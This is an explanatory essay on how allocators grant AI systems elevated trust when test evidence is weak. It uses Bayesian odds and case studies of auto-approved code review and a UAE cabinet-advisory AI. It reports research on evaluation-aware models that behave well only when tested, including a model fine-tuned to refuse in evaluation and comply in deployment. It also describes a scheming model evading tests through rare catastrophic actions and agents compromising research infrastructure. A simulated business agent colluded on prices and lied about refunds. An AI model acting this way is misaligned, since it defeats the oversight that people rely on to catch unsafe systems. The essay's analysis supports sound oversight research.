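# Giving AI Systems Elevated Trust on Uninformative Evidence

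## What it means to give an AI system elevated trust

Elevated trust is authority to act, or to judge other systems, with less checking than is usual for AI systems. The usual checks include a programmer reading code before it goes live, or a user approving a command before it runs. During 2026, software companies, AI developers and at least one national government gave AI systems elevated trust for work ranging from merging code to advising a cabinet.

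The allocator is whoever decides which system gets such a role. Ideally, an allocator would choose based on how each candidate behaves in the role, and tests are supposed to approximate that. Often they cannot, because every serious candidate passes or because a system behaves differently once it can tell that it is being tested. The allocator then relies on prior signals, meaning anything it knew about a system before testing it for the role, such as its developer's name or its predecessors' record. The first choice can come to look right whether or not it was, because the chosen system builds a working record and its rivals have no chance to do the same.

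No single research literature covers this problem. AI evaluation researchers study the tests. Economists have modelled signalling and discrimination, and sociologists have studied how early advantages accumulate, but they worked on people and markets. Applying their results to AI systems is an inference unless someone has checked that they hold there.

### Trust, trustworthiness and capability

Philosophers usually treat trust as an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness as a property of the person or thing trusted. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) build on this distinction and call trust justified when the person's evidence gives good reason for it. A person can therefore be justified in trusting a system that turns out to be untrustworthy.

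Elevated trust is a grant of authority to act without a check, so it differs from both the attitude of trust and the property of trustworthiness. An outsider could detect it by reading a configuration file. A manager can switch off human review while feeling uneasy about it, and a user who is fully confident in an assistant may still have to approve its every command. A related debate in philosophy, over whether an AI's output should replace a person's own reasons or only add to them, is about what to believe rather than what a system may do.

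Users' habits suggest that people can give an AI system elevated trust without carefully judging whether it is warranted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The 3% could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless, or that people have stopped reading them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons why users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approve commands they do not fully understand.

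A capable system can still be unreliable. It may be excellent at finding bugs and still approve a change that the code's owners have forbidden. Manzini and colleagues therefore ask for evidence of alignment as well as competence, where alignment means a fit between the interests and values of the assistant, its developer and its user. For an allocator, a reliable system has enough of both that it would behave acceptably in the role itself, whatever it does in tests. This is a stronger sense of reliability than Manzini and colleagues use. They take it to mean predictability, so a system that failed in the same way every time would count as reliable.

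Some philosophers object that machines are not proper objects of trust, since they have no motives or commitments to betray. That objection concerns trust as an attitude, and an allocator can delegate a task to a system without holding any view about its inner life. One reply is that people can trust a system indirectly, through those who built or tested it. This reply is important for allocation because an allocator who picks a system for its developer's name is trusting it in this way.

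### Four roles

Software teams offer a clear example. Programmers propose changes as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reads before anyone merges them into the main code. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web hosting company dropped that rule for a repository that holds its sign-up flow and customer dashboard. A classifier built on Google's Gemini model labels each change as high or low risk, and an agent approves the low-risk ones. Before giving the agent this authority, engineers examined past human reviews and found that over half of pull requests had received approval without any comments. They also ran the classifier silently, adjusting its instructions for about three weeks, and then let staff see and dispute its labels.

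Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. These results are good but limited, because engineers chose which changes to send for review, so the two groups may have already differed, and a faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault. The classifier also labeled 92% of security changes high-risk, leaving other safeguards to catch the remaining 8%.

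Other teams have given AI systems similar trust. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product with about a million lines of code, all of which Codex wrote. Human review of changes is optional, and agents often merge their own work. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The tool follows a system at Meta that automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a language model's review.

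A system can also receive authority to judge other systems. OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network, and must ask the user before doing anything outside it. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent running on GPT-5.4 Thinking decides whether to approve these requests instead of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval to go outside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of them, and 3 ended with a question to the user.

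OpenAI had two sorts of evidence for this grant. On internal traffic from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which mainly measures convenience. Dangerous actions are the reason for having a reviewer, but they are rare in real traffic, so OpenAI had the least real data on them and relied on partly synthetic cases to test safety. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, such as irreversible operations beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that planted hostile instructions in the agent's material. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teamers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model that strategically hides its intent could write a request that looks benign.

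Using an AI system to research its successors carries a further risk, because a fault in the system could pass into the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces what the company calls an automated research intern, a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were logging 3.1 workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an agent to classify which tasks had succeeded, so part of what it knew about its agents came from another agent. The company has also taken back some authority. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents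 had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down its training service and later restored it with tighter restrictions.

Advice on high-stakes decisions is the hardest of these roles to score. The Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* announced that the country's National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Council of Ministers, and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies, from January 2026. Its tasks include analysing those bodies' decisions in real time. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes it as holding those seats. Because the system only advises, it has elevated trust to the extent that ministers rely on analysis nobody has checked, and real-time analysis leaves little time for checking. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors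 for all UAE government* reports that the rollout followed successful trials with the Cabinet. Such trials can show whether ministers found the advice useful, but it may take years to learn whether the advice was good, and nobody can observe what the opposite decision would have brought.

### Who allocates, and what they can see

Developers know the most about an AI system because they know how it was trained, can read its internal traffic, and learn of incidents first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Outsiders therefore depend on what developers choose to publish. A developer that gives its own model a role is also judging its own product, and has commercial reasons to judge it favorably.

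A deploying organisation usually knows much less about the model than its developer does, and much more about the work. Vercel, for example, could count reverts in its own repository, which no outside benchmark would have measured. Anthropic encourages its customers to gather this kind of evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) covers the November launch of a suite of code-review agents. One part of the suite, Claude Approvals, can approve changes under a policy that the customer writes. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run it in an observe-only mode, which reports the decisions it would make under the policy without enforcing them.

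Within an organisation, the allocator may be a single engineer, and a system can gain authority without anyone having considered whether it should. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documentation, once the prerequisites are in place, anyone who can merge a policy file into a repository's default branch can turn on the feature that lets Claude approve changes, though an owner of the organisation's account can turn it off everywhere. The documentation also warns that some settings grant more than their author may have intended. For example, a rule that lets Claude approve changes does not by itself start a code review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change.

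Governments can run trials, as the UAE did, but cabinet decisions do not repeat often enough to yield anything like a revert rate. Individual users have the least to go on, since they see only a command on the screen and whatever the developer has published. They can also misjudge how much trust they are granting. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules cover an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers allowing an interpreter essentially equivalent to allowing any command. Anthropic has also made auto mode, in which a classifier screens actions, the default on several of its plans, so for users who never open the settings, the developer in effect decides how much trust to grant.

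### Degrees of trust

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes trust in an AI system as a spectrum. At one end, people treat the system as maximally untrusted. They assume that it may be scheming against them and design their safeguards to hold even if it is. At the other end is full deference, where people use and trust the system for everything and no longer have control, in the sense that they would be in trouble if it were badly misaligned.

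Each component can vary continuously and independently of the others. Vercel's classifier has a consequential job but very little freedom to act, because it has no tools and its output can trigger only an approval or a warning comment. OpenAI's research agents do far more varied work, under monitoring and human direction. Greenblatt writes that people can defer fully to AI systems on some tasks while keeping control of others, and he expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference does.

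The team that builds Claude Code varies trust by task. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the aim as spending as little human time on review as possible without increasing reverts or incidents. A classifier sorts changes by risk, according to a Japanese trade-press summary, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* (@IT). Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, need no human approval once the automated checks pass. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest changes need approval from two. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by over 40%. The fall is encouraging, though a shift towards smaller and safer changes would also lower the share.

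Greenblatt examines how to make deference go well when there is little time. In doing so, he mostly sets aside scheming and anything else that would make behavioural tests badly misleading, such as a system's awareness that it is being tested. An allocator with only test results has to consider these possibilities.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has a standard account of how much a test result should change an allocator's mind. The prior is the probability that the allocator gives to a system's being reliable before seeing the result. The posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

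P(reliable | pass) = P(pass | reliable) × P(reliable) / P(pass)

The vertical bar means "given". The same rule holds for an unreliable system, with "unreliable" in place of "reliable" throughout. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(pass), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves a simpler form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a system is reliable divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 75% means 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the result from a reliable system divided by the probability of getting it from an unreliable one.

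Suppose an allocator thinks a system is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and the system passes a test that 90% of reliable systems and 30% of unreliable ones pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 90 / 30 = 3, so the odds that the system is reliable rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability from 50% to 75%. If both groups passed equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the allocator would learn nothing. A result with a ratio close to 1 is uninformative evidence, no matter how difficult the test was or how high the score.

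The rule also requires the allocator to count each piece of evidence only once. If a developer's good reputation rests largely on its models' scores on the same test, the prior already includes some of the evidence from the new pass, and multiplying by the full ratio would overstate the case for trust.

### Systems A and B

Suppose a company wants to choose one AI system to approve code changes without human review. System A comes from a developer with a good record, and the company thinks it is 90% likely to be reliable. System B comes from a new developer, and the company thinks it is 70% likely to be reliable. Here, "reliable" means that the system would keep making acceptable decisions to approve or refuse changes in the company's own repository, month after month, without anyone checking them. The percentages are assumed for this example, and the sharp line between reliable and unreliable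 is a simplification, since real systems vary in how reliable they are.

The odds that A is reliable start at 9 to 1, and the odds for B start at 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. The company gives both systems the same test, and both pass. How much this changes the odds depends on how often an unreliable system would also pass.

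## When test results cannot separate reliable systems from unreliable ones

Suppose the test is easy, and 95% of unreliable systems pass it along with 98% of reliable ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03. If both systems pass, multiplying by this ratio raises A's odds of being reliable from 9 to about 9.3 and B's from 2.33 to 2.41. The company has learned almost nothing, because A's probability of being reliable has risen only from 90% to 90.3% and B's from 70% to 70.6%.

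Now suppose the test is strict, so that 98% of reliable systems still pass but only 5% of unreliable ones do. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6, and a pass takes A to 99.4% and B to 97.9%. A's lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than 2, but A's odds are still almost four times B's because the same ratio multiplies both. B's chance of being unreliable is now about 2%, compared with 29% after the easy test, so the company might accept B's slightly higher risk if B were cheaper or better at finding bugs.

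Failing the easy test is more informative than passing it, since 5% of unreliable systems fail and only 2% of reliable ones do. Even so, a failure would not change the company's choice:

| Result | Easy test: A | Easy test: B | Strict test: A | Strict test: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90.3% | 70.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| A fails, B passes | 78.3% | 70.6% | 15.9% | 97.9% |

Even if A failed the easy test and B passed it, A would still look more likely to be reliable. No result on this test could make B the better choice, so the company could have skipped it and picked the developer with the better record. Results on the strict test could make B look more reliable than A.

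To know whether its test can separate reliable systems from unreliable ones, the company needs to know how often each kind passes. It can estimate the pass rate for reliable systems by testing some that have already done similar work well. To estimate the rate for unreliable systems, it needs some that it knows are unreliable, and it may not have any.

### Missing, weak, ambiguous and uninformative evidence

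An allocator can lack good evidence in several ways, and each calls for a different response. Evidence is missing when nobody has run a test or published the result. The estimate then stays at the prior, and the allocator can see the gap. Weak evidence has a modest likelihood ratio, such as 2, so it slightly favours one conclusion, and collecting more may be worthwhile.

The allocator cannot settle on a ratio when the evidence is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* gives the example of behavioural red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model act badly. They may be looking for signs of scheming, where a model deliberately tries to subvert its developer's safety measures. If they search hard enough, they will probably find bad behaviour in any model, because cleverly chosen inputs can confuse models that are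 not scheming. One expert could treat an alarming transcript as strong evidence of scheming while another dismissed it as a product of the search, and more transcripts from the same search would not settle the disagreement.

Uninformative evidence, whose likelihood ratio is close to one, is the easiest of these to mistake for good evidence, because a score of 99% looks equally impressive whether or not an unreliable system would also have achieved it. An allocator with excellent scores may be relying on reputation as heavily as one with no test results, but without knowing it.

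### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when all serious candidates score near the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, contains several examples. On a simulation of technical support for a telecoms company, five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored between 98.0% and 99.3%. A buyer choosing among them for this work would learn very little from these scores.

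Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had saturated its tests of hacking ability. The model solved nearly all the Cybench challenges when given thirty attempts at each, although it scored only 66% on another test, CyberGym. The company concluded that it could no longer use these tests to track progress. Its staff had already seen the model do things that the tests did not capture. On automated AI research, the model had roughly reached the scores that would once have been treated as decisive, and Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey.

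Developers can respond by writing harder tests, with mixed results. Recent models scored almost perfectly on Anthropic's older test of how models handle harmful and harmless requests, which used about 6,000 handwritten prompts. Anthropic then generated 140,000 new prompts, half of them harmful requests with less obvious intent and half harmless requests with elaborate justifications. Four Claude models still responded harmlessly to between 98.4% and 99.3% of the harmful requests. Opus 4.5 scored 0.1 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6, which was statistically significant because there were so many prompts. But when Anthropic read the responses, it found no meaningful difference in safety, so the gap in scores would not help an allocator choose between the two models.

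The models differed more on the harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of them and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. This is useful to a customer who wants fewer needless refusals, but it does not show which model a company could safely leave unsupervised.

A saturated test can still be worth keeping. How well a test separates systems depends on the candidates as well as the questions, so a test that cannot separate the finalists may still expose a poor system added later. Whoever decides which system to trust can reasonably require a pass, as long as they do not treat it as a reason to prefer one finalist to another.

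### Systems that can tell they are being tested

A high score is also less useful if the system behaves well only when it detects a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and it may change how the model behaves in the test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a formal account of what testers can infer when a model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested.

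In this account, an evaluation regime E is a finite testing procedure that can produce only some of the exchanges a system might have with the world. A hypothesis θ specifies how the system would act in every possible exchange, including those the test cannot produce. Each hypothesis gives a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability that the system takes action a given the history h of the exchange and any further cue z.

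Santos-Grueiro defines a system as evaluation-aware if its actions depend on a cue that carries some information about the testing procedure. The cue might be a stock phrase in the instructions or a suspiciously tidy set of files. The system doesn't need a concept of a test or an intention to deceive. The definition covers both a system that strategically behaves well when it detects a test and a fragile one that breaks down when a familiar cue disappears.

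A test can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis predicts the same distribution of test results. When two hypotheses about a system's alignment do predict the same distribution, Santos-Grueiro calls them normatively indistinguishable. The main theorem shows that this happens under three assumptions:

- The tester observes only a finite set of exchanges.
- The possible hypotheses include some on which the system acts on cues about the test.
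- Two different hypotheses agree about everything the system would do in the test and disagree about what it would do elsewhere.

So no behavioural test using this procedure can tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of any test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the system's moves, averaged over the cues that might be present. The tester's moves and the cues do not depend on which hypothesis is true, and by assumption the system's moves are the same under both. Every transcript is therefore equally probable under either hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, however many times the procedure is repeated.

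The third assumption does most of the work, because it supposes from the start that the test cannot reach the place where the two hypotheses differ. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit and does not claim that tests are useless or that well-behaved models are deceptive. The theorem also leaves out something an allocator needs to know, which is how common such systems are. Let s be the share of unreliable systems that would behave exactly like reliable ones in the strict test, while the rest would pass 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass becomes:

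0.98 / (0.98 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s))

If s is zero, the ratio is 19.6, as before. It falls to 6.9 if one unreliable system in ten can behave well for the test, and to 1.9 if half can. The allocator cannot work out s from the system's score and has to estimate it in some other way.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulation in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into lava. Guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the test, but are there only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees too few guardrails. Across 100,000 runs, the two failed the test at almost the same rate, 0.009% and 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

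In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples whose opening instructions indicated either an evaluation or a deployment. The model learned to print a label meaning "refuse" during evaluation and one meaning "comply" during deployment. It chose the right label every time on prompts it had not seen before. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single graphics processor was enough to produce this behavior, and a tester using only the evaluation instructions would never have seen the "comply" label.

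The switch was also easy to break. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, the model printed the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It printed neither label in two-thirds of cases, and 959 of the 960 valid labels it did print were refusals, even though about half came after instructions meant to indicate deployment. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that behaviour in a fixed test is a poor guide to behaviour under slightly different conditions. The result also suggests that a tester who varied the wording would have noticed something wrong. Since the model learned the switch from examples written to teach it, the experiment does not show how often models acquire such behaviour by themselves.

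More realistic tests should help, and the paper gives a bound on how much:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

Here I is how much information the cues carry about whether the system is in a test or in deployment, and V is the largest possible difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. If the cues carry no information, the system must behave the same way in both settings. But if they carry even 0.03 bits, the bound allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points, so an almost realistic test guarantees little about behavior in deployment.

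### What testers learned about Claude Opus 4.6

Evaluation awareness affected the safety testing of Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour, an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo states that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

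Apollo could therefore report on the model's awareness but draw no conclusion about its alignment. It treated the result as about equally likely whether or not the model was aligned. Saying so matters because a bare summary, such as "external testers found no serious misalignment", would be accurate but sound like a pass.

The UK government's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early version of Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage. It also measured the model's awareness of tests in two ways. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. But when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. An allocator who only counted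 the models' remarks would have concluded that test awareness was falling, even though the newer model was better at recognising tests.

Evaluation awareness also complicates comparisons between developers. Anthropic ran Petri, its open-source tool for automated behavioural audits, on its own and other developers' models. Opus 4.6 had the best or nearly the best scores on the safety measures, but the Claude models also showed more evaluation awareness than the other developers' models. The better scores may reflect better behaviour, a greater ability to recognise the audit, or both.

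Recognising a test does no harm if the system would have behaved the same way anyway. Anthropic therefore checked whether Opus 4.6 behaved differently because it recognised tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a text about an AI undergoing testing with its activity on a text about an ordinary conversation. They then suppressed the difference while the model worked through a set of audits. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. Suppressing unrelated patterns had much smaller effects.

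Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users. More reassuringly, the model almost never attempted blackmail or research sabotage, even with its awareness suppressed. But the suppression was incomplete. In the blackmail test, internal signs of awareness remained fairly common after the model had almost stopped mentioning it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes a similar rise in misaligned behaviour in an earlier model in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, and says that questions about causality remain open.

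Evidence from 2026 suggests that models' awareness of being tested is becoming harder to detect. An online review, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos acted as though it knew it was in a test but showed no sign of this in its written reasoning. In May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warned that awareness was increasingly affecting black-box tests for deception, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs.

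In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) ran eleven tests of whether models can reason about themselves and their circumstances, and five of whether they can get around oversight. None of the models showed concerning levels of either ability. They argue that a model that cannot pass these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. This argument does not require predicting how a model would choose to behave, but it does assume that the model tried its best on the tests. The work first circulated in 2025, so its results do not cover the models of 2026.

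### Tests that measure something else

A test can also be uninformative because it measures the wrong property. A capability is something a system can do if it tries, while a propensity is something it tends to do. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that propensities matter more as models reach the maximum scores on capability tests, because the models may then have dangerous abilities they could choose to use.

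Some safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. Developers could therefore present ordinary progress as progress on safety. An allocator using such a test would see similar scores for equally capable systems, whether or not they were reliable. If the unreliable candidate were the more capable one, a high score could even count slightly against reliability.

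Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. A questionnaire on extraversion, for example, should give high scores to people who behave like extraverts. Two papers in 2026 questioned whether common alignment tests meet this standard. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young examined tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Treating the answers as evidence about an AI agent assumes that the same model would act as it said when software lets it take real actions, and that its behaviour in one real situation predicts its behaviour in others.

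In one of their examples, a model answering a questionnaire might read that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. An agent at work in the company would instead see a stream of chat messages, emails, policy documents and files. News of the replacement might be in one cheerful email among many. Nobody would list copying itself as an option, so the agent would have to notice the opportunity, decide what to do and carry it out over many steps. The authors concede that their evidence is preliminary and that it remains open whether questionnaire answers predict how agents behave.

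In a pilot audit, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through its graphical interface instead of replying in a chat. Testers saw kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one case, the model put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Opus 4.5 gave similar results. The models' near-perfect record of refusing harmful requests in conversation was therefore a poor predictor of how they would act when using office software.

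Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, that deployed behaviour depends on more than the model. They write it as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the context, including the users and the arrangements for oversight. Testing M alone cannot show what B will be unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. For instance, two clinics could use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other first has the model ask about the patient's allergies and current medicines. The model would behave differently in the two clinics, and testing it alone could not show this.

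Two trained coders scored sixteen alignment benchmarks on eight properties that matter when people work with a deployed system. None measured whether a model helps its user check the answer. In a separate experiment with three leading models and 180 transcripts, instructions to help users check answers raised one model to the maximum score and had no measurable effect on another. An allocator therefore cannot assume that instructions that work with one system will work with its replacement.

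This gap matters more in some roles than in others. A system that advises ministers, as in the United Arab Emirates, should help them check its analysis. When a system merges code without review, there is no user to help, so a company would learn more from its decisions on real code changes.

A test can also reveal something its designers were not trying to measure. Andon Labs uses a simulated vending-machine business to test how well models can run a company over a long period. Opus 4.6 achieved the best result to that point, but it also colluded on prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. Its instructions were to do what it takes to maximise profits, so it might have behaved better with different ones. Even so, a company considering the model for negotiations with suppliers would probably learn more from these incidents than from another 99% score on a test of harmful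 requests.

### Rare failures and short trials

Suppose a company finds a realistic test that measures the right thing, and the system cannot tell it from real work. The test may still be too short to catch rare failures. If a system fails on a fraction p of tasks, and the failures are independent of one another, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is:

(1 − p)^n

Statisticians use this formula to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. By convention, they look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

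p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 tasks without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is under 3 / 300, or 1%. If the system approves 1,000 code changes a week, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost ten bad approvals. Vercel's record of no reverts among 671 unreviewed changes gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.45% on the revert rate, or one change in 220.

A short trial also does little to separate reliable systems from unreliable ones. Suppose a reliable system fails once in 10,000 tasks and an unreliable one fails once in 1,000. The reliable system has a 97% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, and the unreliable one has a 74% chance. A clean record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which would take A from 90% to 92.2% and B from 70% to 75.4%. Over 3,000 tasks, the ratio would be about 15. An allocator therefore has to decide how rare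 a failure it cares about before choosing the length of a trial.

No practical trial is long enough to show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. The software engineers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), when designers of flight-control software had a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what someone with almost no initial opinion about a system's failure rate should believe after watching it run for t hours without a failure. If all failure rates seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it will run for another u hours without failing is t / (t + u). A thousand hours without a failure therefore imply only a 50% chance of a thousand more, and a 50% chance of a billion more would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or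 about 114,000 years.

Someone who is nevertheless confident in such a system must be drawing on other evidence, such as its design or how its developer works. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such sources and doubted that any could compensate for the limits of testing. They were writing about conventional software, so applying their argument to AI systems is an inference. Most roles for AI systems require far less reliability than one failure in a billion hours, which makes testing more useful. But developers replace models often, and each replacement restarts the count of hours unless the allocator also relies on the previous model's record.

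A scheming system could evade testing by causing harm very rarely. Redwood Research considers a model that does so on a tiny, arbitrary share of its inputs, and estimates that a developer could probably test a thousandth as many inputs as the model would receive in use. Suppose the model will handle a million tasks and do something catastrophic on one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of finding nothing, while in use the model would cause about ten catastrophes. The model would not need to recognise the test. The strategy works poorly if the model has only a few chances to do serious harm, because a system that acts so rarely would probably miss all of them.

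### Whether many weak results add up

Developers run dozens of tests, and many weak results can together be strong evidence if they are independent. Independence means that once we know whether a system is reliable, its result on one test doesn't help us predict its result on another. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so even tests as easy as the one that 98% of reliable and 95% of unreliable systems pass would eventually be useful. A reliable system would need about 245 such tests, on average, to build up as much evidence as one pass on the strict test.

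Likelihood ratios from test results that share a cause cannot be multiplied as if the results were independent. Suppose reliable systems pass each of ten tests 90% of the time. One unreliable system in ten recognises all of the tests and behaves just like a reliable system in them, while the other nine pass each test 45% of the time. An unreliable system then has a 49.5% chance of passing any one test, so a single pass is about 1.8 times as likely from a reliable system as from an unreliable one (0.90 / 0.495). An allocator who treated ten passes as independent would raise the unrounded ratio to the tenth power and get about 395, but the correct ratio for ten passes is about 9.9.

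The results differ because the early tests remove most of the unreliable systems that cannot recognise a test. Most of the unreliable systems that remain can recognise one, so further tests of the same kind do not catch them. The ratio cannot exceed 1 / s, where s is the share of unreliable systems that the tests cannot catch. In this example the limit is 10. The correct calculation puts system B at 95.9%, compared with 99.9% under the mistaken one. Another ten passes would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

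Test results can also share causes other than evaluation awareness. Several benchmarks may all track capability, or may all use short conversations when the role involves weeks of work. One faulty AI grader could also score them all. In its Petri audits, Anthropic reduced the effect of any single grader's biases by averaging scores from three grader models made by different developers. But all three graders read the same transcripts, so a system that recognised the audit and behaved well could satisfy all three.

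Redwood Research reaches a similar limit in a different way. To block 95% of scheming models while blocking only 10% of harmless ones, a developer needs the evidence that clears a model to be about 20 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a scheming one. A technique that gives the right answer 90% of the time falls short, because its ratio is only 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. If the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming, a clean result from this technique would lower that chance to 2.7%, compared with 1.2% for a ratio of 20.

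Redwood thinks that behavioural red-teaming might achieve a likelihood ratio of 2 in practice, which would leave the probability of scheming at 11%. It is more hopeful about finding evidence that a model is scheming, because catching a model exploiting a security hole and lying about it to escape would be strong evidence. To reach a ratio of 20 in favour of the conclusion that a model is not scheming, a developer would have to be at least 95% sure that no scheming model could pass its tests undetected.

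## What credentials and prior signals can tell an allocator

An allocator's beliefs barely change when its tests are uninformative, so its choice depends on how it formed its prior. Much of that prior usually comes from credentials, which are public, easy-to-read prior signals such as a leaderboard rank or a well-known name. A credential has a likelihood ratio, just as a test result does.

Suppose 80% of the systems that could safely merge code without review rank in the top ten of some leaderboard, and so do 60% of the systems that could not. A top-ten rank then has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which would raise a 50% probability that a system can safely do this job to only 57%. The ratio can differ between roles, since a rank that is weak evidence about merging code might be stronger evidence about answering customers' questions.

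### The credentials that AI systems carry

Each credential is evidence of reliability only if a further fact holds, and each has other possible explanations:

| Credential | Evidence of reliability in the role if... | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name | the developer's training and testing produce systems that behave acceptably in this kind of work | size, age or marketing |
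| Model family | the traits that made earlier models reliable carry over to this one | a shared brand across quite different models |
| Leaderboard rank | systems that do well on the leaderboard's tasks also behave well unsupervised | general capability, or practice on similar tasks |
| Certificate | unreliable systems would have failed the assessment, and it covered the version on offer | ability to pay, or good paperwork |
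| Published safety documents | developers of unreliable systems could not publish the same results | a large policy staff, or a legal duty to publish |
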